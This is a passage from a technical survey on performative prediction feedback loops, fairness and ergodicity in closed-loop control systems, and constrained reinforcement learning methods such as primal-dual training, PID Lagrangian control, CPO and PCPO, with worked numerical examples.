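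Several later papers extend the condition to more cases. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data of which only part responds to the model. If a share $a$ does not respond, the factor $eL/m$ is multiplied by $1-a$, so the video's 1.2 would fall to 0.96 if a fifth of the data did not respond. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) measures distance between predictions instead of parameters, because a network's loss is not convex in its parameters. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami fit each version of the model to data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one, and prove convergence for a broader class of problems. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), $eL/m$ also determines whether valid uncertainty guarantees are achievable once the model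 has settled.

### A settled model can break the limit

Suppose the platform must keep average viewing of the video at or below 0.5 hours. With $e = 0.5$, retraining settles at 0.6 hours, which breaks the limit. Viewing first exceeds the limit in the third version. The first version, which predicts zero, produces 0.3 hours of viewing, the second produces 0.45, and the third produces 0.525.

With $e = 1.2$ and the penalty, the loop settles at a prediction of 1.0 hour. Actual viewing is then $0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5$ hours, three times the limit. The penalty makes the loop converge by holding the prediction below what people watch, so the settled prediction understates the violation.

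When $e = 0.5$, the platform could meet the limit by predicting 0.4, which produces 0.5 hours. But ordinary retraining would then move the prediction to 0.5, then 0.55 and on towards 0.6. To stay at 0.4, the platform has to change what it optimises. A penalty of 0.25 would be enough, while with $e = 1.2$ the platform would need a penalty of 2. Methods for performative learning under constraints build the limit directly into retraining.

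Choosing the right penalty requires knowing $e$, and Hardt shows how to get it from three consecutive versions:

$$e = (1+\delta)\,\frac{\theta_{t+2}-\theta_{t+1}}{\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t}.$$

The third row of the first table gives $e = 1.5 \times 0.16/0.20 = 1.2$. Two retrainings are therefore enough to estimate $e$, provided that the feedback is linear and stays the same from round to round, and that the platform has enough data to measure averages precisely. The differences in the formula shrink as the loop settles, so sampling error distorts a late estimate more than an early one. If the environment drifts, the ratio no longer isolates $e$.

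### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model need not be the best one available. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of all models when each one faces the data that it would itself produce. With $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ as the distribution of data that arrives under $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ as the loss of $\theta$ on a data record $z$, it is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

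Here $\theta$ appears twice, so the optimal model can lower its loss by changing people as well as by describing them accurately.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that can be adapted to lending. In the lending version, half of the borrowers have a good record and half have a poor one. The lender predicts that a share $0.5 + \theta$ of the first group and $0.5 - \theta$ of the second will repay. A high prediction brings better terms, so the actual shares of repayers are $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ and $0.3 - 0.2\theta$.

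| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Good record: predicted and actual repayment | 75% and 75% | 83% and 77% |
| Poor record: predicted and actual repayment | 25% and 25% | 17% and 23% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions that are wrong for both groups. Its error is still lower, because the exaggeration pushes repayment rates towards 0% or 100%, where outcomes are easier to predict than they are near 50%. As a result, fewer borrowers with a poor record repay. A lender that optimises for accuracy after deployment can therefore harm the people it already rates lowest.

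Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model differ by at most $2L_z e/m$, where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change when a record moves by one unit, so the models are close when feedback is weak. In the video example they coincide, because a change in the prediction shifts average viewing without making viewing any easier to predict.

### Strong feedback and the stable signal

Perdomo and colleagues' condition covers feedback that is weak relative to the curvature of the loss. Hardt asks what happens when feedback is strong, and assumes that the average outcome for a video with features $x$ has two parts:

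$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x\,] = s(x) + e\,f(x).$$

The stable signal $s(x)$, which might represent the quality of the video, does not depend on the model. The rest is proportional to the deployed prediction $f(x)$. With a penalty $\delta$, retraining converges whenever $|e| < 1+\delta$, and it converges to

$$f_\delta(x) = \frac{s(x)}{1+\delta-e}.$$

So with a large enough penalty, the platform can make the loop settle however strong the positive feedback is, and the settled predictions rank the videos by their stable signal. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are usually meant to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the purpose is to weaken the feedback.

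The ranking result depends on feedback being equally strong for every video. Hardt also considers feedback that varies with $x$, and his formula then allows the ranking to reverse. Suppose video A has a signal of 0.3 and feedback of 0.5, while video B has a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 0.8. Without a penalty they settle at $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and $0.2/0.2 = 1.0$, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher. A penalty of 0.5 narrowly restores the order, with A at 0.30 and B at 0.29.

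Deployment may also change which visitors and videos appear in the data, by any amount, as long as everything that could appear before still can. The lender that learns only from accepted applicants breaks this condition when it rejects a whole group, because that group's repayments then disappear from its records and no penalty can recover them.

If the feedback and the signal change over time, the loop may never settle on a single model. Hardt proves that the effect of the starting point still fades with repeated retraining when the feedback stays below $1+\delta$ by a fixed margin. If the changes repeat, as with the seasons, the predictions approach a repeating cycle.

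### Mixing several models

Some loops have no stable model. Schools in Wisconsin offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses this to motivate an extreme case. Suppose that every student with a forecast of 0.5 or less gets help and graduates, and that every student with a higher forecast gets no help and doesn't graduate. Every forecast is then wrong, and a model retrained each year on the latest data alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1.

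Fitting each forecast to all past years makes the forecasts converge. Starting from 0, they are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The outcomes keep alternating, so no single forecast is stable, but the collection of forecasts nearly is. Farina and Perdomo call a mixture of models $\epsilon$-stable if drawing a model at random from it gives an average loss within $\epsilon$ of the best single model's loss on the same data.

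They connect this to regret, a standard measure in online learning. After $T$ rounds, regret is the total loss of the models actually deployed minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Their theorem is that an equal mixture of the $T$ models is stable to within

$$\frac{\mathrm{Regret}(T)}{T}.$$

Regret and stability are based on the same comparison, using records that the deployed models produced, so the theorem needs no assumption about how people respond. In the school example, the mixture is 0.24-stable after eight rounds and 0.025-stable after a hundred. The error falls roughly as $1/T$ for squared loss and, at worst, as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for other convex losses. Gradient descent also qualifies, but only when the loss is convex in the parameters, which it isn't for most neural networks.

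Randomising avoids two problems. The first is that some cases, such as the school, have no stable model. The second is that a stable model can be hard to compute. When $eL/m$ is finite but clearly above 1, a stable model exists, but Farina and Perdomo report that Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that finding it is PPAD-complete, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

A stable mixture may not benefit anyone. In the school example, about half of the students get a forecast just above 0.5, receive no help and fail. With a fixed forecast of 0.5, they would all pass. The equal mixture also keeps its worst early members, so the school would have to keep using forecasts of 0 and 1 for a small share of students.

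The regret method may need very many deployments. Farina and Perdomo note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their alternative uses each deployment to rule out some of the remaining parameter values. With $d$ parameters and a convex loss, it finds an $\epsilon$-stable mixture in roughly $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ deployments, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case at high accuracy.

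For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is about 100 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about a million for the regret method on a general convex loss. At 30 releases a year, 100 deployments take more than three years. The guarantee also assumes that people respond to a given model in the same way throughout. With a million parameters, the number of deployments rises to about ten million, so the method suits small models such as credit scorecards.

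If $eL/m$ is at most 1, the platform does not have to keep randomising. The mixture this method finds satisfies a slightly stronger form of stability, and Farina and Perdomo prove that the average of its parameters is then a single stable model. This result includes the case $eL/m = 1$, which Perdomo and colleagues' condition excludes.

### Whether a person's outcome depends on the start

A model that has stopped changing can still treat two similar people very differently for as long as they deal with it, perhaps because one had bad luck early on and never recovered. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) proposes two fairness requirements based on American civil-rights law, one for a single decision and one for the long run.

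Equal treatment concerns one pass through the loop. The system gives everybody the same information, and everybody has the same outcome $y_i(k)$ at that step. Equal impact concerns repeated decisions. Each person's long-run average outcome must exist, must not depend on the initial state of the system, and must be the same for everyone:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} y_i(k) = \bar r \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

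Both definitions have a weaker version that compares only people who share a permitted attribute, such as income.

The two requirements can conflict. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a lender offers up to $50,000 to anyone who has never defaulted. That is equal treatment, but a group with lower incomes will default more often on loans of that size, and the lender will then keep refusing its members. If the lender instead caps each loan at three times the borrower's salary, it treats people differently, but the poorer group may be able to repay and build a credit history.

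Equal impact requires that the system's long-run behaviour not depend on where it started. Mathematicians describe this with an invariant measure, a probability distribution over the system's states that one more step leaves unchanged. A system is uniquely ergodic if it has only one invariant measure and approaches it from every starting point. *Predictability and Fairness in Social Sensing* (Ghosh, Mareček and colleagues, 2020) adds that this property is useful in practice because a simulation then reveals the system's long-run behaviour whatever starting point the engineer chose.

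A loop's long-run outcome can be bad even if it doesn't depend on the starting point. The lender with a fixed cutoff of 5 satisfies equal impact perfectly, because all its customers eventually fall to scores it rejects and everyone's long-run acceptance rate is zero.

Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 households from 2002 to 2020, using American income data for three racial groups. A lender offered mortgages of 3.5 times income and refitted its scorecard each year using past defaults and whether each household earned more than $15,000. Across five trials, the average default rates of the groups and of individual households fell towards a similar level.

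This is weak evidence for equal impact. The simulation draws a new income for each household every year, so poverty does not persist as it does in life, and a household with an income of $50,000 has a more than 99.9% chance of repaying. The lender also accepts everyone for the first two years of every trial, so the trials do not test whether different starting conditions would change the outcome.

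### How a controller can lock in the start

An energy company that coordinates thousands of home devices cares mainly about their total consumption. It broadcasts one signal to all of them, measures the total and adjusts the signal. Engineers normally use integral action for this, which bases the signal on the running sum of past errors, the gaps between the total and its target. While the total is too low, the sum keeps growing, so the controller removes errors that a simpler one would leave.

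Consider two identical water heaters and a target of one heater on at a time. Each heater switches on when the signal $h_k$ reaches 0.8, switches off when it falls to 0.2, and otherwise stays as it is. Control engineers call this dependence on the previous state hysteresis. With $n_k$ heaters on, the controller sets

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + 0.1\,(1 - n_k).$$

If the signal starts at 0.5 with the first heater on and the second off, the total is exactly right, so the error is zero and the signal stays at 0.5. Neither heater reaches a switching point, so the first household always has hot water and the second never does. If the second heater had been on at the start instead, only the second household would have hot water. This happens even though both heaters follow the same rule and receive the same signal, and the controller meets its target at every step.

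Changing the rule to $h_{k+1} = 0.99\,h_k + 0.1\,(1-n_k)$ makes the controller give past errors gradually less weight. The signal drifts down from 0.5 and switches the first heater off after 92 steps. From then on, the two heaters switch on and off together, each running slightly less than half the time, regardless of which was on at the start. The households now have equal long-run averages, but the total swings between 0 and 2 and never equals the target.

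*On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) proved that the problem is not limited to hysteresis. In its model, users choose at random among finitely many actions, with probabilities that depend continuously on the signal. If the controller uses integral action and all the constants are rational numbers, as they are in a digital computer, the loop cannot be uniquely ergodic.

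This happens because, with finitely many actions, the measured errors are all multiples of some fixed step. If each error moves the running sum by a multiple of 0.05, a sum that starts at 0 can only take the values 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on, while one that starts at 0.02 can only take 0.02, 0.07, 0.12 and so on. The two sums are never equal, so the starting value has a lasting effect on the system. The theorem alone does not show that this effect is large enough to matter, since a gap of 0.02 in the signal might have no visible effect.

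Their simulation shows that the controller's starting state can matter a great deal. Ten users compete for five places. At high signals, the first five users each take a place with probability 97% and the other five with probability 3%. At low signals, the probabilities are 2% and 98%. The expected total is therefore five at either extreme, and the controller has no error to correct. Across 2,000 simulated runs from a high starting state, the integral controller held the average total near five. But a user's chance of having a place after 1,000 steps still depended on where the controller had started. A controller that multiplied its memory by 0.99 at each step removed this dependence but left a lasting error in the total.

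Fioravanti and colleagues give conditions under which the loop's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. The controller and the filter that measures the total must both be stable, which rules out integral action. Every response must have a minimum probability above zero, whatever the signal. If users have a finite set of actions, they must also be able to move from any combination of their states to any other, without being confined to a fixed cycle. The water heaters violate the probability condition because the second heater has no chance of switching on when the signal is 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues warn that without a minimum probability some users may monopolise the resource.

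Integral action is common in systems of this kind. Fioravanti and colleagues cite earlier work by some of their group that used it to limit pollution from a fleet of hybrid cars. *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation and Operations of Virtual Power Plants* (2021) extends the negative result to groups of small generators and devices that an operator runs as a single power station, where integral control is standard. *Predictability and Fairness in Load Aggregation with Deadband* (2023) gives conditions that restore ergodicity when the loop contains non-linear parts, such as losses in transmission lines.

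A designer can also build in the randomness. Ghosh and colleagues simulated parked cars in Melbourne that use radio tag readers to search for a missing patient with Alzheimer's disease. Running every reader would drain batteries for little extra coverage, so each car decides at random whether to switch on, with a probability that depends on the broadcast signal and the number of other cars nearby. In the simulations, a car's initial state did not affect how often it took part.

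### Testing a loop by simulation

Proving ergodicity by hand is hard for a system with many parts. *humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit for this, built on the machine-learning library PyTorch. The user describes each part of the loop in code, including the controller, the filter, the delays and the groups of people with their probabilities of responding. The toolkit can handle several connected AI systems, such as one that sets incentives for drivers and another that sets them for passengers.

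It then estimates whether the loop contracts on average. Let $F_j$ be the possible one-step changes of the whole system, each with probability $p_j$. The condition is that some constant $C$ below 1 satisfies

$$\sum_j p_j\,\frac{\|F_j(x)-F_j(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|} < C \quad \text{for all pairs of different states } x, x'.$$

If a step halves the distance between two states half the time and stretches it by a factor of 1.2 otherwise, the average factor is 0.85 and the two histories converge. The water heaters fail this test. When the signal is at 0.5, the state with the first heater on and the state with the second on both stay as they are, so the distance between them doesn't change and the factor is exactly 1.

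The toolkit estimates the factor from simulated runs, but the condition must hold for every pair of states. Runs that always begin with both heaters off would miss the lock-in. Nazarov and colleagues name scale as the main limitation. Methods with a bound on their error can handle neural networks with depths and widths in the hundreds, while methods that handle networks of any size have no such bound. The estimate also applies only to the response probabilities the user entered. If a lender assumes that every rejected applicant has at least a 5% chance of applying again, the test may pass even though some real applicants have given up for good.

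## Training a policy under a constraint

The video platform could hold viewing at its limit with a penalty of 0.25, but to calculate that penalty it had to know how strongly its predictions drive viewing. A primal-dual method finds a suitable penalty by trial, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit.

### The primal-dual loop

The method starts from the Lagrangian, which charges a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit:

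$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big).$$

With $\lambda$ fixed, maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning in which the reward at each time step is the original reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Training repeats three steps.

1. Improve the policy for the priced reward, with one gradient step or many.
2. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its expected cost $C$.
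3. Update the price to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment.

Suppose a delivery drone can fly fast, which earns a reward of 10 per flight and causes 3 violations on average, or carefully, which earns 6 and causes none. The limit is one expected violation per flight, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the first step always finds the better option under the current penalty per violation.

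| Round | Price | Better option | Violations per flight | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Fast | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | Careful | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | Careful | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | Fast | 3 | 2.0 |

From round 2 on, the loop repeats a three-round cycle of one fast policy followed by two careful ones. Over a cycle, the drone averages one violation per flight, exactly the limit, and earns 7.33. But no single round has one violation, and if training stops after round 5, the final policy commits three times as many violations as the limit allows.

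### What duality guarantees

For any multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the highest value of $L$ is at least the best performance possible within the limit, because the penalty term never lowers the score of a policy that respects the limit. The dual value is the lowest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the best performance within the limit. For the drone, flying fast scores $10 - 2\lambda$ and flying carefully scores $6 + \lambda$. The higher of the two scores is smallest where they are equal, at $\lambda = 4/3$, so the dual value is about 7.33.

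If the drone must always fly the same way, it can earn at most 6 within the limit, and the gap is 1.33. If it can choose at random before each flight and flies fast one time in three, it earns 7.33 on average with one expected violation, and the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for every constrained Markov decision process with bounded rewards that meets Slater's condition. The result is not obvious, because performance and cost are non-convex functions of the policy. The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action. Reward and cost are linear in this measure. Any weighted average of two occupation measures is also the occupation measure of some randomised policy, so the problem becomes a linear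 programme, for which duality is exact.

A neural network cannot represent every policy, and this opens a small gap. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, and that rewards and costs are at most 1 per step. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{(1+\lambda)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lambda$ is the best price for a slightly tighter limit. With $\lambda = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible total of 100. Paternain and colleagues add that most networks in use fall short of this assumption, because they output only the mean of an action distribution and sometimes its variance. A drone with such a network cannot divide its flights between passing left and right of a tree without sometimes aiming at the tree.

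The theorem compares two optimal values but doesn't establish that training reaches either. To prove convergence, Paternain and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm comes within a fixed error of the best policy for every penalty weight, which gradient training of a neural network isn't guaranteed to do. They compared exact solutions with gradient steps on a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved each penalised problem exactly, the gap between the two values vanished. With a single gradient step per round, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

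Strong duality can also fail when the dynamics are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in a range, and the policy must meet its limit for the worst value. The duality gap is positive unless the two ends of the range coincide. An engineer who trains against a range of possible payloads therefore cannot assume that any Lagrange multiplier will produce the best policy.

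### Getting a usable final policy

The usual guarantees for primal-dual training apply to a mixture of all the policies it produces. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that deploying this mixture means storing every policy and drawing one at random, and that the limit holds only on average across draws. Engineers normally deploy the last policy, which may be among those that violate the limit most.

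One remedy is to reward randomness with a small bonus proportional to the policy's entropy. The best policy then changes gradually as the penalty for violations changes. In the drone example, with a bonus weight of 1, the expected number of violations is 2.95, 2.24, 0.94 and 1.00 in the first four rounds, and it stays at 1.00 after that. The final policy flies fast one time in three.

Lu and colleagues prove that a method of this kind brings the final policy within an error $\epsilon$ of both the optimum and the limit using roughly $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ policy-gradient evaluations. Halving the error takes about 11 times as many evaluations. An earlier method for tasks of fixed length had a guarantee of $1/\epsilon^{10}$, which means about a thousand times as many for each halving. The new proofs cover only small state spaces and simple policies built on good features, so they do not extend to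 deep networks.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the switching instead of suppressing it. The policy receives the multiplier as part of its state, and the multiplier keeps updating after deployment. The drone would then continue to alternate between fast and careful flights and meet its limit on average over time.

### Why training oscillates

The third step of the loop adds each violation to a running total, so the multiplier is an integral controller like the one that locked out a water heater in the previous section. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses this to explain why costs swing above and below the limit during training.

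The simplest example has one parameter. Maximise $-(x-2)^2/2$ subject to $x = 1$, and let both the parameter and the multiplier change continuously, with a multiplier rate of 4:

$$\dot x = 2 - x - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = 4\,(x-1).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives an equation for the error $e = x - 1$:

$$\ddot e + \dot e + 4e = 0.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Its damping ratio, which is the friction divided by the minimum needed to prevent oscillation, is $1/(2\sqrt{4}) = 0.25$. Because the ratio is below 1, the system overshoots and swings back.

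Adding a term proportional to the current violation makes $\lambda$ equal to the running total plus $3(x-1)$. The equation becomes $\ddot e + 4\dot e + 4e = 0$, and the damping ratio rises to 1. For this problem, an integral rate $K_I$ and a proportional strength $K_P$ give a damping ratio of $(1+K_P)/(2\sqrt{K_I})$. Both columns of $x$ below start from the unconstrained optimum, $x = 2$, with a running total of zero.

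| Time | $x$, integral only | $\lambda$, integral only | $x$, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

The correct value of the multiplier is 1. Under integral control, the multiplier keeps rising until $x$ first reaches the limit, where it peaks at more than twice the correct value. This pushes $x$ far below 1. The multiplier then falls too low, and $x$ exceeds the limit again. The multiplier never reaches zero, so the path is the same if the constraint is $x \le 1$.

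Updating the multiplier more slowly also removes the oscillation. At a rate of 0.25, the damping ratio is 1 without any proportional term, but $x$ approaches the limit from above and is still 0.41 over it at time 4. Many convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that this can lead to many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

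### PID control of the multiplier

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard tool in industry, responds to the present error, the sum of past errors and the current trend. Let $C_n$ be the measured cost in round $n$. Stooke and colleagues replace the update of the multiplier with

$$\Delta_n = C_n - d, \qquad I_n = (I_{n-1} + \Delta_n)_+, \qquad \partial_n = (C_n - C_{n-1})_+,$$

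$$\lambda_n = \big(K_P\,\Delta_n + K_I\,I_n + K_D\,\partial_n\big)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The derivative term acts only when the cost is rising, so it resists an approach to the limit without slowing a retreat from it. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ recovers the ordinary multiplier.

In this example, the cost limit is 25 and the gains are $K_P = 0.05$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.1$. The cost has risen from 28 to 30, and the running total of cost above the limit was 40 before this round. The proportional, integral and derivative terms are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20, so the Lagrange multiplier is 0.90. If the cost then drops to 24, the multiplier falls to 0.39. With the integral term alone, it would have fallen only from 0.45 to 0.44.

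A large Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ can make the policy's gradient steps too large, so the method divides the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, which leaves the best policy unchanged. When $\lambda = 9$, for example, the reward gets a tenth of the weight in each step and the cost gets nine tenths.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. With an ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. They varied the integral rate over several orders of magnitude in four environments, and adding a proportional term reduced cumulative violation at every rate below 0.1. On a task with a four-legged robot, adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

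They also found that raising the integral rate made the oscillations smaller. This seems to contradict the damping formula, but the difference comes from the starting point. If $x$ starts on the limit with a multiplier of zero, as when a robot is just learning to move fast enough to hit things, $x$ overshoots by 0.36 at a rate of 4 but by only 0.09 at a rate of 100. In their experiments, raising the rate also made the multiplier jump between its extremes from one round to the next, which reduced the final reward. Proportional control kept both the cost and the multiplier steady.

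The best gains depend on the units of reward, because multiplying all rewards by 10 also makes the right Lagrange multiplier 10 times larger. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Training curves on a simple task then stayed nearly identical when they scaled the rewards up or down by a factor of 10. An engineer still has to choose three gains, and *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different method, says that PID makes training smoother but requires extra tuning.

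### Later controllers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, add two parts taken from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The first is a moving target that starts at the policy's current cost and tightens gradually to the limit. If the cost is level at the start, the target is

$$r(t) = d + (C_0 - d)(1 + ct)\,e^{-ct}.$$

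With a starting cost of 60, a limit of 25 and $c = 0.1$ per round, the target is 51 after 10 rounds and 26 after 50. The second part, an observer, keeps a running estimate of everything else that is changing the cost, such as the policy's own learning. The controller subtracts this estimate instead of waiting for those effects to accumulate. PID control is a special case of the full rule.

The table gives the share of training during which the policy exceeded its limit. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and DDPG are two other reinforcement learning algorithms. The tasks are simulated driving problems.

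| Algorithm and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG, RacecarGoal | 71% | 72% | 68% |

The improvement is large for PPO and TRPO, though runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 19 to 25 points for PPO on RacecarGoal. Zhang and colleagues' own tests contradict their claim that the method removes the need for trial-and-error tuning. With PPO on RacecarGoal, changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. That was still below the 79% for PID, but even the best controllers in the table exceeded the limit for more than a quarter of training.

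*SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) explains what each PID term does to the optimisation. The integral term enforces the constraint. The proportional term has the same effect as adding a squared penalty on the violation, an older technique called the augmented Lagrangian. The derivative term slows movement in directions that change the constraint. In the scalar example, a derivative gain of 1 would halve the speed of $x$. As the gain grows without bound, the method approaches one that moves only along the constraint.

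They also deal with integrator windup. While a policy is well inside its limit, an unclipped running total grows increasingly negative, so the multiplier responds late when the cost rises. Their controller feeds the clipped multiplier back into the total, which draws it towards zero. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) similarly updates the total with the difference between the applied multiplier and the stored one. Centorrino and colleagues prove convergence for convex problems, which do not include training neural-network policies.

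A controller cannot correct a violation that does not appear in its measurements. If a learned estimate puts the cost at 20 when the true cost is 30, a controller with a limit of 25 lowers the penalty even though the limit is being violated. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore keeps the PID rule and corrects the cost estimate that goes into it.

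### Constrained policy optimisation

Primal-dual training tolerates violations while the price adapts. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of *Constrained Policy Optimization*, is designed to keep each new policy close to the limit throughout training. It relies on advantages. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more reward the current policy expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ than if it acts as usual, and $A_C(s,a)$ is the same quantity for cost. From policy $\pi_n$, the next policy solves

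$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi_n) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_n) \le \rho.$$

The states in these averages come from runs of the old policy and the actions from the new one, so the estimates are reliable only while the two policies visit similar states. The last condition defines a trust region by capping the average KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

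For a neural network, CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. The resulting problem is small and quick to solve. CPO recomputes the multiplier at each update instead of keeping a running total, so it avoids the quarter-cycle delay of integral control. A line search then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If no step in the trust region can meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest.

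The bound given earlier on how far one update can exceed the limit is even looser when cost advantages are larger. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.01$ as before, and a largest cost advantage of 1, the bound is about 1,400 cost units. Reducing it to 1 unit would require a $\rho$ of about five billionths, two million times smaller. Much of the looseness comes from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 here. The evidence for how well CPO works in practice therefore comes more from its experiments than from this bound.

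In simulations with a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, CPO held costs close to the limit, and it tracked the limit almost exactly on the two point-mass tasks. Primal-dual training usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it along the way. With the ant, it stayed near the limit until about round 350, when the ant learned to run and costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but greatly reduced its reward. In most tasks CPO also had a safety margin, because its cost included the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state.

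### Projecting back to the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, a method that updates the policy in two steps. It first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring the limit, and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit.

A policy with two parameters shows how this differs from CPO. Suppose each unit of the first parameter adds 3 to reward and 1 to cost, each unit of the second adds 4 to reward and nothing to cost, and the trust region allows a step of length 1. The best step for reward alone is $(0.6, 0.8)$.

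| Method | Start 0.2 below the limit | Start 1.5 above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Step $(0.2, 0.98)$, reward +4.5 | Step $(-1, 0)$, reward −3.0, still 0.5 over |
| PCPO | Step $(0.2, 0.8)$, reward +3.8 | Step $(-1.5, 0.8)$, reward −1.3, limit met |

CPO gains more reward than PCPO when the starting policy meets the limit, because it considers the limit and the trust region together. If the starting policy violates the limit, PCPO gets back within it in one step and gives up less reward than CPO, but that step has length 1.7 and ends outside the trust region, where the estimates are less reliable. PCPO's worst-case bound equals CPO's when the current policy meets the limit and grows with the size of any violation.

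Yang and colleagues compared the methods on two robot tasks and two traffic tasks. The traffic tasks had fairness limits, such as letting no light stay red for more than 7 seconds. Across all four tasks, PCPO averaged 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods. Measuring "nearest" in PCPO by the distance between parameters gave fewer violations, while using KL divergence gave steadier gains in reward.

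### Recent comparisons

No single method does best in recent benchmarks. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) compares methods on planning problems from operations research. CPO, FOCOPS (a first-order method designed to avoid CPO's matrix inversion) and TRPO with a multiplier gave the most stable balance between reward and violations. A PID-controlled version of soft actor-critic was best in one environment and competitive in a few others.

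On Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) reports the following results for PPO.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier: reward, cost | PID: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 18.5, 38.4 | 16.8, 18.5 |
| Car, reaching goals | 22.1, 48.5 | 19.5, 20.8 |
| Ant, running | 35.2, 85.4 | 30.5, 35.8 |

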